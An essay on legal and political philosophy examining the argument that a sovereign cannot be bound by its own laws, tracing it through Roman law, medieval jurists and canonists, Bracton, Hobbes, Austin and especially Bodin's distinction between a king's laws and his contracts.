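# The argument that a sovereign cannot be bound by its own laws

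## What does the argument say, and what is it to be bound?

According to one of the older arguments in legal and political philosophy, a sovereign's own laws cannot bind it because no law binds someone who can make and repeal every law. The French jurist Jean Bodin used this argument in 1576 to place kings above their own statutes. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave it its best-known English wording in 1651, and the jurist John Austin reworked it in 1832 to fit a country in which king and parliament made the law together. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of the International Rule of Law?*, calls the difficulty "the Hobbesian problem", and adds that Hobbes himself did not consider it a problem.

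The argument matters because the rule of law means that rulers are subject to the law like everyone else, and if the argument is sound, this is false of at least one person or body in every state. That leaves what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) describes as "rule by law", where the state uses law to control its citizens but tries never to let law control the state.

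### Sovereigns, commands and repeal

A sovereign is the person or body that makes law for everyone in a state and takes orders from no one. Hobbes says in "Of Civill Lawes", chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, that the sovereign may be one man or an assembly. Austin, according to lecture notes from Pomona College, defines the sovereign as the person or body that most of the society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys no other human being. The definition specifies a human being because the argument concerns positive law, meaning law that human beings make. Bodin, Hobbes and Austin all left the ruler under the law of God.

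Hobbes held that all law is command addressed to someone who already has an obligation to obey. So a law needs two parties, one to give the order and one to take it. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined*, Austin concluded that a law a government sets to itself is a law only "through a metaphor".

Repeal cancels a law, and Hobbes thought that only another law, and so only the lawmaker, can do this. But repeal does not fit neatly into the view of law as command. A statute that abolishes an old tax orders nobody to do anything, so Austin excluded repealing laws from his class of laws properly so called. The short form of the argument relies on these laws, although Austin treated them as a minor exception.

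### Three arguments that travel together

There are really three arguments here. They start from different premises, and an objection to one may leave the others standing.

The repeal argument goes like this:

1. The sovereign can repeal any positive law whenever it likes.
2. Whoever can get free of a rule whenever he likes is free of it already.
3. So the sovereign is already free of every positive law, and none of them binds it.

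Hobbes states the second premise as "he is free, that can be free when he will". The argument depends almost entirely on this premise, since the power to repeal laws is just part of what a sovereign is supposed to have.

The no-superior argument starts from the idea of command:

1. A positive law is a command that a human superior gives to someone who owes obedience.
2. Nobody is his own superior.
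3. The sovereign has no other human superior.
4. So no positive law binds the sovereign.

The no-superior argument does not depend on the power to repeal. If a sovereign somehow made a law that nobody could ever repeal, the no-superior argument would still apply to that law, but the repeal argument would not. A town council can repeal its own parking bylaw, but until it does, the parliament above it can order it to obey the bylaw. The repeal argument, if it works at all, therefore frees the council from its bylaw, while the no-superior argument does not.

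The regress argument is about judges:

1. Suppose the law does bind the sovereign. Then somebody must have the right to judge whether the sovereign has broken it, and to punish the breach.
2. Whoever may judge and punish the sovereign stands above it, and is the real sovereign.
3. If the law binds this new sovereign as well, it needs a judge in its turn, and so on without end.
4. No state can contain an endless line of judges, so somewhere in it there is a sovereign that the law does not bind.

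This conclusion is weaker than the other two because it places somebody above the law without specifying who. It could be a king or a supreme court, and Waldron reports that many supporters of judicial review admit that a court with nobody above it raises something like Hobbes's problem again. Hobbes put the regress and no-superior arguments in consecutive sentences of chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, so they are easy to mistake for a single argument.

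### Why sovereignty has to be in one piece

All three arguments assume that a single person or body holds all the powers of government. In some states, though, an assembly makes the laws and a court applies them, with judges whom the assembly cannot dismiss. If the assembly breaks one of its own statutes, it can repeal the statute for the future, but only the court can acquit it of what it has already done. Even if the assembly tries to repeal the statute retroactively, the court decides whether the repeal takes effect. A court that breaks the statute can interpret it generously but cannot repeal it. Neither body can release itself alone, so the repeal argument does not apply.

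The no-superior argument also fails, because each body answers to the other on some matter. The regress argument works only if judging the sovereign makes a judge sovereign in everything, but this court can only decide cases under laws that somebody else makes.

In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, the eighteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes warned that a ruler who keeps the army but gives away the power to raise money keeps the army in vain. He blamed the English Civil War on the belief that these powers were divided among the king, Lords and Commons. So although the argument looks purely logical, one of its premises is a prediction about what happens to states, and that prediction could be false. Waldron thinks the American example refuted the claim that a divided polity cannot stand, though he allows that conflict and paralysis are still a real worry when state bodies hold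 one another to the law.

A defender can avoid the forecast by counting all the separate bodies as a single sovereign, as Austin did for Britain with the king, Lords and Commons. The argument survives, but it then places only the whole body above the law. Austin says an act of Parliament may bind any member of that body, including one who voted for it, and could make even the king answerable in law if he assented to it. Waldron (2023), in *Faces of the Rule of Law*, treats the difficulty as one that the people who write constitutions have to find a way around.

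### Four ways of being bound

So much for "sovereign". The word "bound" is just as slippery, and it can mean at least four things.

A person may be bound by a duty, which is a requirement to act or refrain from acting, and can still breach it. For example, a driver who has a duty to stop at a red light can drive through it, but doing so is wrong.

A person can also be bound by lacking a legal power. Lawyers call this a disability, a usage that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld fixed in 1913. An act attempted without the necessary power is void, meaning that it has no legal effect, rather than wrongful. A child who signs a will, for example, commits no offence, but the will is not valid. Austin gives the example of a king who alone issues a proclamation and claims that it has the force of a statute. It would bind nobody, so subjects could legally ignore it. The king would face no penalty,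 but officials who tried to enforce the proclamation could be taken to court. Law & Liberty's *Thinking About the Rule of Law* includes both ideas in the rule of law, under which rulers have only the powers that law grants them and answer to law for how they use them.

Facing a sanction is different again, because it means being liable to a penalty that somebody has the authority to impose. Austin came close to merging duty with sanction. If a lawmaker provided no way to enforce a rule in court, Austin classed the rule with "positive morality", his name for rules that opinion upholds. People ordinarily keep duty and sanction further apart, and would say that a debtor who has fled beyond the reach of every court still owes the money.

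Finally, public opinion or financial cost may restrain a sovereign in practice, whatever the law provides. Austin's example is the act of attainder, a statute by which Parliament condemned people after the fact. Parliament could legally pass one, but it habitually avoided legislating in that way. The public approved of the habit, and breaking it would probably bring censure and possibly resistance. Financial cost can restrain a government even when nobody disapproves of its actions, as when lenders charge more to one that has defaulted before. David Law (2006), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, points out that the more powerful a sovereign is, the harder it may be for it to make commitments that others believe. A king who convinces everybody that no law binds him may therefore find it harder to borrow.

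The three arguments count against some of these senses of being bound more than others. The regress argument is about judges and punishments, so at best it shows that the sovereign faces no legal sanction. The sovereign could still have duties that no human judge enforces, and Hobbes believed it had some. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, the sovereign owes the people their safety under the law of nature and answers for it only to God.

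The no-superior argument shows that a sovereign cannot have legal duties, provided that every legal duty comes from a command. I see no way for it to show that a sovereign cannot be under a legal disability, that is, lack a legal power.

Children cannot make wills because the rules about wills do not give them the power, not because anyone orders them not to. A rule about what counts as a statute could limit a sovereign in the same way, an idea H. L. A. Hart later used against Austin. The repeal argument also challenges the idea that a sovereign can have a duty to obey its own laws, and whether it succeeds depends on how one views the period before a rule is repealed. None of the three arguments applies to the constraints of practical consequences and opinion.

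### A tax without a vote

A ruler decrees that nobody may levy a tax without a vote of the estates, the assembly of nobles, clergy and towns. Some years later she wants to levy a tax and expects the estates to refuse. To give the argument a fair chance, suppose she can make and repeal laws by decree, without anyone's consent.

Hobbes would have considered the decree void. He thought the right to raise money was essential to sovereignty, and that a sovereign could not grant such a right away while remaining sovereign. This means that even his sovereign has a disability, since it cannot make a valid grant of that kind. Most people would accept the decree as valid, however, and the example continues on that assumption.

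She might send out the collectors without repealing the rule. If the rule gave her a duty, she has breached it, but the tax is valid and her subjects owe it. If the rule took away her power to tax on her own, the tax is invalid. A merchant then owes nothing, and a collector who takes his silver anyway can be sued, like Austin's officials, although the ruler cannot. Defenders of the repeal argument will reply that she did no wrong, since she could have repealed the rule that same morning. A bolder defender will say that she did repeal it, by acting against it. Customary international law, which grows out of the practice of states, offers a parallel. Waldron mentions the worry that a steady pattern of violations there leads people to conclude that the law has changed. But if every breach by a sovereign counts as a repeal, the argument's conclusion is true by definition, because nothing she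 does could count as breaking a law.

Suppose instead that she repeals the rule and then taxes. Nobody has a complaint under the rule, whether it was a duty or a disability, because it no longer exists. But Hobbes himself says that it takes another law to abrogate a law, and that a law has to be made known to the people it obliges, so she has to announce the repeal. The announcement gives merchants time to hide their silver and lenders time to question whether they can rely on her other decrees. There may also be objections that don't depend on the rule. If she had contracted with the estates to keep it, Bodin would hold her to the contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke held in 1689 that the supreme power cannot take anyone's property without his consent, and that a law which purports to do so is invalid. On his view, the repeal would not have given her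 the power she wanted.

The sovereign could also collect a tax unlawfully and decree a few weeks later that it was lawful all along. A merchant could sue the collectors in the meantime, but the decree would remove the ground of his case before it was heard. Her decision to legalize the tax suggests that the rule bound her until then, though her power to do so with a signature suggests that it bound her only for as long as she allowed it. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom the encyclopedia quotes, described a dictatorship whose system he would not call law. It habitually used retroactive statutes to cure illegalities, but it also had terror in the streets and judges who disregarded the statutes they claimed to enforce, so one retroactive tax decree falls far short of it.

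The repeal argument works only if taxing in breach of the rule is no different in law from repealing the rule and then taxing. The merchant would disagree, at least if the rule took away the sovereign's power to tax alone, because he could then lawfully refuse to pay until she repealed it.

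## Was the Roman emperor above the laws?

Lawyers argued for centuries before Bodin about whether a ruler's own laws bind him, and much of the argument concerned one Latin sentence. In the early third century, the Roman jurist Ulpian wrote *princeps legibus solutus est*, "the prince is released from the laws." The sentence survives because the emperor Justinian's lawyers copied it into the Digest, a collection of extracts from earlier jurists that Justinian issued in 533 and that medieval universities used as a textbook. Fujino (2002) reports in *Princeps legibus solutus* that scholars generally trace the word "absolutism" to the phrase.

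### A remark about marriage law

Ulpian was commenting on the Julian and Papian laws, with which Augustus had tried to make Romans marry and have children by restricting what unmarried and childless people could inherit. The Ames Foundation's *Political Theory in the Glossators*, a set of lecture texts, gives the full passage in English. In it, Ulpian adds that the laws do bind the empress, but that emperors grant her the same privileges they have. This suggests he had only the inheritance rules in mind, since it seems unlikely that emperors routinely exempted their wives from every Roman law.

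The law that gave Vespasian his powers as emperor, around AD 70, supports the narrower reading. Part of it survives on a bronze tablet. One clause releases Vespasian from those statutes that did not bind Augustus, Tiberius or Claudius, which would have been unnecessary if emperors were already free of every law. But another clause allows him to do whatever he thinks is in the interest of the state, and Ulpian was writing well over a century later, when emperors made most new law themselves. A ruling by the emperor Severus Alexander in 232 is closer to Ulpian's time. He said that the law conferring his power had released him from legal formalities, but he still held that an emperor could not claim an inheritance under a defective will, because nothing suits a sovereign so well as living by the laws.

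At some point, then, a set of exemptions became a general principle, and historians disagree about who was responsible. The French legal historian Adhémar Esmein blamed the glossators, the medieval law teachers who explained Justinian's texts in marginal notes. Tierney (1963) reports in *The Prince is Not Bound by the Laws* that Esmein used a lecture in London to congratulate the English on having escaped the glossators' influence. Fritz Schulz thought that Justinian's own lawyers had made the change and that the glossators had faithfully repeated it. Schulz's account fits the Digest better, because the compilers put Ulpian's sentence under a general heading about statutes, where only the title of his book, printed above the extract, still connects it with marriage.

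### The edict of 429

Justinian's lawyers also collected imperial legislation in the Code, which includes a text that seems to contradict Ulpian outright. Lawyers call it *digna vox*, "a worthy saying", after its opening words. In it, the emperor Valentinian III declares that it is worthy of a ruler to profess himself bound by the laws, because his authority depends on the authority of law. He issued it at Ravenna on 11 June 429, when he was nine, so someone else presumably wrote it.

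This text also originally had a narrow purpose. The legal historian Diego Quaglioni, in *Dal costituzionalismo medievale al costituzionalismo moderno*, explains that the compilers cut it from a longer edict about farms on the imperial estates. Some tenants held these farms in perpetuity, and the rest of the edict forbids special grants that would transfer such a farm to someone else, even for a much higher rent. The emperor could still give the tenant the land outright, or let a farm on a temporary lease to a higher bidder as long as the sitting tenant had first refusal.

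Quaglioni quotes the historian Bianchi Fossati Vanzetti's conclusion that the emperor, as legislator, could amend or repeal any law but could not break a law in force to favour one person at another's expense. This distinction, which is irrelevant under the repeal argument, mattered a good deal to a perpetual tenant. A courtier who wanted his farm would have had to get the law changed for every such tenant, instead of obtaining a single signature.

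Emperors also instructed judges to this effect. One constitution in the Code orders them to reject any imperial reply or special grant that conflicts with general law or the public good. Köpcke (2019), in *From Empire to State Jurisdiction*, finds a similar rule in Constantine's legislation, under which imperial replies contrary to law were invalid. Such rules place the emperor under a disability, since a grant that violates them is void. He could repeal the instruction, but until he did, a courtier who relied on such a grant in court would lose.

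### Worthy, but false

The medieval jurists regarded Justinian's books as a single body of law, so they had to make the two texts agree. Accursius, whose notes became the standard gloss in the mid-thirteenth century, asked how the saying could be worthy of a prince when it was false. He rejected the suggestion of some colleagues that the text allows the prince to lie. He answered that the saying is worthy if the prince says that he wants to be bound, not that he is bound.

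That sounds like the absolutism Esmein complained of. Tierney disagrees, and Accursius's other notes give him considerable support. Accursius wrote that when an emperor made a will without the required formalities, nobody could set it aside, citing a Digest rule on arbitration that magistrates of equal or higher rank cannot be compelled. So at least part of the emperor's freedom is that nobody has the standing to act against him. Tierney also quotes a second rule from the same part of the Digest, that a man cannot arbitrate his own dispute, because he would have to give himself orders, and nobody can command or forbid himself. This is very close to a premise of the no-superior argument, and the Romans had stated it about arbitrators more than a thousand years before Hobbes.

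Accursius was also strict about what counted as law. Justinian's textbook, the *Institutes*, contains the maxim that what pleases the prince has the force of law, since the people had transferred their power to him by a "royal law". Accursius commented that not every word of the prince is law, just as not every word of a judge is a judgment. According to *digna vox*, the emperor's authority depends on law, and Accursius took this to mean the royal law. He read the Code's statement that everything belongs to the prince to mean that everything is under the prince's protection and jurisdiction, so that "my book does not belong to the prince".

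Tierney therefore seems right that Accursius did not defend arbitrary rule. But Accursius conceded Ulpian's view that the prince is not bound to obey a valid law, and left obedience to the prince's own will.

### Guidance and punishment

In his *Summa theologiae*, around 1270, Thomas Aquinas tried to define more exactly what the prince is free from. He distinguished the law's directive force, which guides conduct, from its coercive force, which punishes. He argued that the prince is free from the coercive force because, properly speaking, nobody compels himself, and because nobody may pass sentence on the prince. The directive force still applies, so the prince ought to obey of his own accord, and God will judge him if he does not.

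If only one magistrate in a town can impose fines, nobody can fine him for speeding, but the speed limit still applies to him. On this view, the prince likewise has a duty to obey the law, and Aquinas concedes only that nobody can punish him for breaking it. Quaglioni reads Aquinas as conceding more, that nobody can put himself under a legal obligation, so the prince is bound to the law only morally. But Aquinas's verb is *cogere*, to compel, and a person can legally owe a debt even when no court can compel him to pay it.

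Aquinas also wrote that the prince is above the law in another way, because he can change it or grant exemptions from it when that is expedient. He did not infer from this that the prince may ignore a law he has left unchanged.

The Italian jurists of the fourteenth century conceded more to the emperor. Cino da Pistoia held that the emperor is free of the laws as a matter of necessity but wants them to bind him as a matter of honour. He reasoned, much as Hobbes later would, that the laws come from the emperor and get their authority from him, so they cannot bind him so tightly that he cannot act against them. Cino's pupil Bartolus of Sassoferrato agreed that the emperor submits to the laws voluntarily, not by necessity.

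Baldus de Ubaldis, writing at the end of the century, said that the prince "must" live by the laws only as a debt of honour. He distinguished the prince's ordinary power, which *Digna vox* concerns, from his supreme and absolute power, which is not under the law. According to the historian Ennio Cortese, whom Quaglioni cites, jurists reserved absolute power for exceptional use. But a prince who breaks a law can always claim that he was using his absolute power, and Baldus's distinction gives his subjects little basis for disputing that claim.

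### A bridle for the king

In England, the thirteenth-century treatise attributed to the judge Henry de Bracton puts the king "under God and under the law, because law makes the king". Esmein's praise of the English looks a little odd, because Bracton took much of his case from Roman texts. He cites *digna vox* and also discusses the maxim that what pleases the prince has the force of law. He reads the maxim as referring to what the king has properly decided after deliberating with his magnates, not to whatever he happens to want. This sets a condition on how the king makes law, which goes further than asking him to behave well.

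Bracton concedes that subjects have almost no way to enforce the law against the king. In passages printed in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Property*, he says that the king has no equal in his realm, since an equal has no authority over an equal, and so he certainly has no superior. No writ runs against the king, so nobody can start an ordinary lawsuit against him. A subject can only petition him to correct what he has done, and if he refuses, "it is punishment enough for him that he await God's vengeance".

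One passage, the so-called "Addition about Charters", contradicts this by making the law and the king's court of earls and barons his superiors on earth. If the king is without a bridle, that is, without law, the earls and barons ought to put one on him. The argument rests on a pun, since the Latin word for earls, *comites*, also means companions, and "he who has a partner has a master". Scholars dispute whether Bracton wrote the passage or someone else added it later. It fits badly with his statement elsewhere that no one may even question the king's acts, let alone oppose them.

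The Addition recognizes the difficulty behind the regress argument. If the barons too are without a bridle, it says, the subjects will cry out to God, who will send a foreign nation to destroy king and barons alike. The line of judges therefore ends only with God, and the last humans in it still have nobody above them who can try them in court.

### Why a prince's contracts bind him

The jurists who thought that only honour tied the prince to his laws believed that his promises bound him much more strictly. They asked whether an emperor who makes an agreement with a city has to keep it. Bartolus held that he does, and rejected the obvious argument that an emperor is exempt because he is free of the laws. Agreements belong to the *ius gentium*, the law that the Romans believed all peoples share. Bartolus held that this law is unchangeable, so the prince cannot repeal the rule that agreements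 must be kept, which he did not make.

This does not refute the repeal argument, but it excludes contracts from it. Baldus followed Cino in applying the same reasoning to later rulers. If an emperor makes peace or a settlement with his subjects for the public good, his successor may not break it unless the subjects obtained it by fraud. Cino had gone further and allowed subjects to resist a lord who used unjust and notorious violence against them. Bodin later kept the distinction between a king's laws and his contracts.

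Guido of Suzzara, a jurist of the late thirteenth century, thought a prince could bind himself to his laws in the same way, by promising to obey them. He wrote that submitting to the laws is voluntary at first but necessary afterwards, and compared it to an agreement to go to arbitration, which nobody has to make but which the parties must honour once they have made it. If a case arose, he wrote, the emperor's own procurator, a financial official, would judge it.

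Guido's comparison is the boldest of the medieval answers, because it turns the prince's good will into a duty. It works best where the prince has made the promise to someone. An arbitration agreement has two parties, and either can hold the other to it. *Digna vox* is a declaration to the world, so a defender could say that the emperor announced a policy and promised nothing to anyone. The tenants on the imperial estates would be in a stronger position, since the edict protected them in particular and they may have relied on it.

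### Popes and their successors

The canonists, who taught Church law, dealt with a ruler, the pope, who had even fewer rivals than the emperor. In a letter of 1200 about the election of a bishop of Worcester, Pope Innocent III considered a rule that his predecessor Alexander III had issued at a church council, which voided the election of men born outside marriage. Innocent claimed that he could still grant exemptions from it, because Alexander could not have reduced the power of successors who held the same office, and an equal has no command over an equal.

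The Romans had applied this principle to magistrates who held office at the same time. Innocent applied it to successive popes, and English lawyers later reasoned similarly about Parliament. The principle means that no pope can make a rule that his successors cannot lift, but the council's rule still applied to every cathedral chapter that had not obtained a dispensation. The principle is also compatible with Baldus's view that a settlement binds the next emperor, because Baldus held that natural law, not his predecessor's command, required the new emperor to keep it.

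Hostiensis, a cardinal and canonist who died in 1271, stated the pope's position in its strongest form. He held that the pope stands above all laws and councils and that no law binds him, although it is fitting for him to follow the written law unless he has sufficient reason to depart from it. If he departs from it without such a reason, nobody can accuse or condemn him unless he is a heretic. But others can and should warn him, privately or even publicly, when he sins gravely, and a terrible judgment awaits him if he dies without repenting. Hostiensis joked that he would not deny the pope the power to turn squares into circles, provided that he did not subvert the faith.

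A later cardinal, Johannes Monachus, accepted that the pope was above the law, but only above purely positive law. He was considering whether a pope could try someone without first summoning him. The argument in favour was that the pope is above the law and that Ulpian had said the prince was released from it. Johannes replied that nobody can be above a law he has not laid down, and the pope had laid down neither divine nor natural law. He then argued that the summons belongs to natural law, because a judge cannot properly know a case without hearing the accused. He added that even God, in Genesis, summoned Adam before sentencing him.

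Johannes therefore bases the extent of the pope's freedom from law on his power to make and unmake it, as the repeal argument does, and derives a limit from this. The limit depends on the claim that a summons is part of natural law, and if a pope disagreed, there would be no human court above him to settle the matter.

### A will made in Venice

Bartolus may have had a different kind of answer, which does not depend on honour or God. He lived in the Italian city-states of the fourteenth century, which made their own laws although Roman law treated the emperor as ruler of the world. Bartolus defended them with the formula that the city is its own emperor. Many modern scholars, including Waldron, think he let the facts override the law by reasoning that the cities had no superior because they obeyed none. Köpcke thinks they misread him, and relies mainly on a passage about wills.

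Roman law normally required seven witnesses for a will, or five in the countryside when seven could not be found. Suppose that a Venetian statute requires only two or three. Earlier jurists thought that the statute needed the emperor's consent, and looked for signs that he had given it, such as his tolerating the statute. Bartolus wrote that it was valid even if the emperor knew nothing about it. He argued from other parts of Roman law, not simply from the fact that the Venetians followed the statute. Roman law let local legislation reduce the formalities for proving a will, let a father divide his property among his children before two witnesses, and recognised that each people has laws of its own.

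If Köpcke is right, Bartolus was treating Roman law as a body of rules independent of the emperor's will, which determine when his consent is necessary. The emperor's commands are then law only because those rules make them so. Nobody could tell a lawmaker's laws from his wishes without at least a rule setting the form and procedure for a valid enactment, so an emperor who ignores that procedure makes no law.

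Köpcke acknowledges that Bartolus, a jurist, did not spell out this philosophy, and his direct comment on *digna vox*, that the emperor submits to the law voluntarily, is much like everyone else's. But the two positions are compatible, because Bartolus could concede that nobody can make the emperor obey the law on wills and still hold that he must follow the rules of lawmaking to change it. The harder case is an emperor who uses those rules to change the rules themselves.

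## Why did Bodin free the king from his laws but not from his contracts?

Bodin took many of the legal materials in *Six Books of the Commonwealth* from Bartolus, Baldus and the canonists. He published the book early in 1576, fourteen years into France's civil wars between Catholics and Protestants. Catholics in Paris had massacred Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day in August 1572. Protestant writers such as François Hotman and Theodore Beza argued that the king's power came originally from the people, and that magistrates and the Estates General, France's national assembly, should limit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin* explains that the book was partly a defence of the monarchy against these writers.

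Yet Bodin soon obstructed the king over money. He sat for the commoners of Vermandois when the Estates General met at Blois that winter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*, he opposed two royal requests for subsidies, and also the permanent disposal of crown land, which he considered the property of the people. His theory allows both positions, since it frees the king from his own laws but holds him to his contracts and forbids him to take his subjects' money at will.

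### Absolute and perpetual power

Bodin defines sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a commonwealth, and complains that no jurist or philosopher had defined it before him. "Perpetual" excludes anyone who holds power for a fixed term or at somebody else's pleasure. A Roman dictator could give orders to everybody, but he was an agent of the people and became a subject again when his term ended. Power for life counts as perpetual if the people gave it away outright. If perpetual power had to outlast its holder, only strictly hereditary kings would be sovereign, and Bodin thought there were very few of those.

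All princes are subject to the laws of God and nature, so if "absolute" meant free from every law, there would be no sovereigns. Exemption from human law is not enough to make someone sovereign. The Romans released Pompey from their laws for five years, but he remained a subject because they could still command him.

In a passage from his *Method for the Easy Comprehension of History* (1566), translated in the Ames Foundation's *Humanists*, Bodin lists five sovereign powers, with the appointment of magistrates first and the making and repealing of laws second. Ten years later, he treated lawmaking as the chief power, containing all the others. The central question about the sovereign is therefore how he relates to his own laws.

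### Why his own laws do not bind him

The argument in Book I, chapter 8, goes roughly like this:

1. A law is a command that the sovereign gives to his subjects.
2. A king's laws have force only during his lifetime, unless his successor confirms them, so a king is not bound by his predecessors' laws.
3. He is still less bound by his own, because a person can be subject to a law that somebody else makes but cannot bind himself in a matter that depends on his own free will.
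4. So the king cannot be subject to his own laws, even if he wants to be.

For the second step, Bodin points to French practice. When a new king came to the throne, corporations, individual officers of the crown and even the high courts asked him to confirm their privileges.

This gives less support to the third step than "still less" suggests. A dead king's laws lapse because he is dead, and that reason doesn't apply to a living king's laws. Bodin also allows the new king to confirm old laws tacitly. They are then in effect his own laws, and whether his own laws bind him is still an open question. The argument therefore depends on the claim about free will.

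Bodin supports that claim with a maxim from Roman law, apparently Digest 45.1.108, that a promise creates no obligation if it depends on the promiser's own will. The maxim makes sense for promises between private people. If a man says that he will pay his neighbour ten gold pieces if he feels like it, he owes nothing, because nothing he does could break the promise.

A decree that nobody may export grain has no such condition in it. Bodin finds one in the formula that closed French edicts, "for such is our good pleasure", which he takes to show that the king's laws come only from his free will. But contracts also come from free will, and Bodin thinks they bind. The maxim can separate laws from contracts only if it is about how an obligation ends rather than how it begins. The king can end a law by himself but needs the other party's consent to end a contract. On this interpretation, Bodin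 combines the repeal argument with the no-superior argument.

Bodin also extended this freedom to aristocracies and popular states. He says that being above the law is even more useful for the ruling class of an aristocracy than for a king, and that it is inevitable in a popular state. There the rulers and the ruled are a single body, so the people as a whole cannot bind themselves by their own laws.

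### How contracts differ

Bodin complains that many writers had confused the prince's laws with his covenants, or contracts. A law binds the subjects but not its maker, whereas a covenant is mutual and binds both sides equally, so neither can break it to the other's harm without the other's consent. The prince has the same privilege here as a private person, so he can escape a promise that was obtained from him by fraud or intimidation, or that he made by mistake.

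Suppose a king issues an edict on the width of cloth and borrows silver from the merchants of Lyon. He can repeal the edict the next morning if it proves inconvenient, but he still owes the silver, and only the merchants can release him from the debt.

Bodin says the king is doubly obliged to keep his word, because natural equity requires everyone to keep agreements and because the king is the guarantor of the promises his subjects make to one another. As guarantor, he has to keep good faith even to his own disadvantage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the king's honour as a separate reason and quotes Bodin's remark that there is "no more detestable crime in a prince" than breaking an oath.

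The point about the guarantor does not prove that the king must keep his own contracts, though it has the advantage that it does not assume anyone above him. A king whose courts make a draper pay his debts looks bad if he defaults on his own. But he could enforce everyone else's contracts and exempt himself, which would be unfair but not contradictory. To show that he may not do this, Bodin needs natural equity, a rule that the king did not make and cannot repeal.

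Bartolus had based the prince's contracts on the law of nations, which he thought unchangeable. Bodin could not do the same, because he held that the law of nations binds a king no more than the king's own laws do. If part of it is unjust, the king can disallow that part in his own kingdom, as the French had done with slavery. If contracts rested only on the law of nations, a king could cancel his debts by repealing it, so Bodin needed a basis for contracts that the king could not repeal.

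Bodin considers the objection that if natural law binds the prince, and the civil law is reasonable and fair, then the civil law must bind him too. He replies that it depends on the law. A law against homicide only repeats what God and nature already command, and it binds the prince more strictly than any subject. If a law is merely useful, like the edict on cloth, the prince can amend or annul it as he chooses, provided the change does not harm anyone without just cause.

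The king is therefore free from law only in matters of convenience, while natural law still governs questions of justice. But Bodin concludes too quickly that because the king can annul a useful law, it does not bind him. If a law forbids cloth of a certain width, the king does not annul that law by wearing the cloth.

### The laws of Aragon

An oath to keep the laws of the country seems to combine a law with a contract. According to Bodin, a prince who promises only himself that he will obey his laws is not bound, just as no one is bound by an oath to himself. But if he promises another prince or his subjects, and they have an interest in his keeping the promise, he is bound whether or not he swore.

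This test excludes very little, because most laws affect somebody's interests. If a king tells the weavers that he will keep the edict on cloth, and they buy new looms, it is hard to say whether he has announced a policy or made a contract.

In the kingdom of Aragon, when the Estates petitioned for an ordinance and granted the king money in return, lawyers called the result a "contractual law". They held that it strictly bound the king, although his other laws did not, but admitted that he could override it once its purpose no longer applied.

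Bodin accepts all this but dislikes the idea that a king has to be paid to keep his word. He says a prince's bare word should be as sacred as a divine pronouncement, and that it loses its force if people think they can trust him only under oath or for money. But he then weakens his concession considerably. If a law the prince has sworn to keep is no longer just, the prince can set it aside without his subjects' consent, though he must name the law, since a general repudiation is not enough.

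So the promise to keep a law holds only while the law remains just, and the king decides whether it does. This looks uncomfortably like the promise to pay ten gold pieces if one feels like it. Bodin could answer that justice is a different standard from the king's pleasure, so a king who falsely claims that a law has become unjust breaks his word, like a debtor who falsely claims to have paid. That is a fair answer, but the Estates of Aragon, unlike a creditor, have no judge to whom they can take their case, because no judge is above the king.

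By Bodin's own definition, if the Estates pay the king for a law, the bargain is a covenant, and he should need their consent to end it. Perhaps he can be excused for the same reason a private person is released from an unjust promise. Even so, deputies who had voted a subsidy in return for the law might reasonably ask for the money back.

If the law is still just, Bodin says that the prince ought not to break his promise and "indeed cannot contravene it". "Ought not" describes a duty, but "cannot" might mean that the king lacks the legal power to break the promise, so that any attempt would be void. The choice of verb is weak evidence, because the wording comes from M. J. Tooley's abridged English translation. The Ames Foundation rejected Tooley's translation of a later chapter as too abbreviated and interpretive to use.

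### A dead king's promises

A king's laws may lapse when he dies, but Bodin says that whether his debts also lapse depends on how the new king came to the throne. If he succeeds as his predecessor's natural heir, he takes on the old king's promises as any heir does. If he succeeds by the laws and customs of the realm, his predecessor's oath binds him only in what benefits the kingdom.

The exception resembles Baldus's rule about settlements made for the public good, and it gives lenders a reason to ask what the king wants the money for. Someone who had lent money for a city's walls could argue that the loan had benefited the kingdom, but a jeweller who had sold the old king a necklace on credit would find this harder to argue.

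### Property and taxes

Natural law also protects private property. Bodin applies to kings God's command not to take or even covet the goods of others. A king may acquire a subject's property only by purchase, exchange or lawful confiscation, when he can make peace with an enemy in no other way, or for some comparable just cause. Bodin says that no prince in the world has the right to levy taxes at will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he listed seven sources of public income, beginning with the royal domain, and allowed taxes on subjects only when the others had failed and the state's survival required it.

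On this theory, the ruler who decreed that nobody may levy a tax without a vote of the estates is not bound by her decree, because it is her own law. But the decree largely repeats a rule of natural law that does bind her, so repealing it would gain her very little. If she then taxed her subjects without a vote, she would still be taking their property without their consent, and she would need a just cause such as an invasion.

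If she had promised the estates to keep the rule in return for a subsidy, she would also be bound by natural equity to keep that promise. She could not break it by declaring the rule had become unjust, unless it really had. If the decree had dealt with something merely useful, such as the town where the estates meet, she could have changed it whenever she liked.

Bodin says that the Estates can only petition and have no power to command or decide anything. According to the encyclopedia, he also counts taxation among the sovereign's powers. This seems to contradict the fact that the king has to ask the Estates for money and they can refuse. The likeliest explanation is that they consent as owners of the money, not as lawmakers. A king who wants to buy a vineyard also needs the owner's agreement, but this doesn't give the owner a share in the government of France.

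In practice, the difference is smaller. An assembly that controls the money can usually demand laws in exchange, as the Estates of Aragon did. Hobbes's warning about giving away the power to raise money applies to Bodin's king, at least in peacetime.

### Who judges the king?

Bodin answers with a saying he attributes to Marcus Aurelius: magistrates judge private persons, the prince judges the magistrates, and God judges the prince. The king is therefore the highest human judge. If he seizes a merchant's silver, he commits what Bodin calls treason against God, but no human court can try him for it.

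Subjects can do little about it themselves. Bodin says they owe obedience to edicts that are not contrary to God's law, which seems to let an officer refuse an order to murder an innocent man. But he also says a subject may never properly disobey the prince's laws on the pretext that honour and justice require it. Natural law binds the king wherever honour and justice are concerned, so the exception for subjects is much narrower than the limits on the king.

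The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Bodin held that subjects may not resist a legitimate monarch, even if he acts like a tyrant, but may kill a usurper under some conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says instead that he supported a right of resistance in general but opposed taking up arms. They agree that he rejected armed revolt against a lawful king, which some Huguenots claimed as a right.

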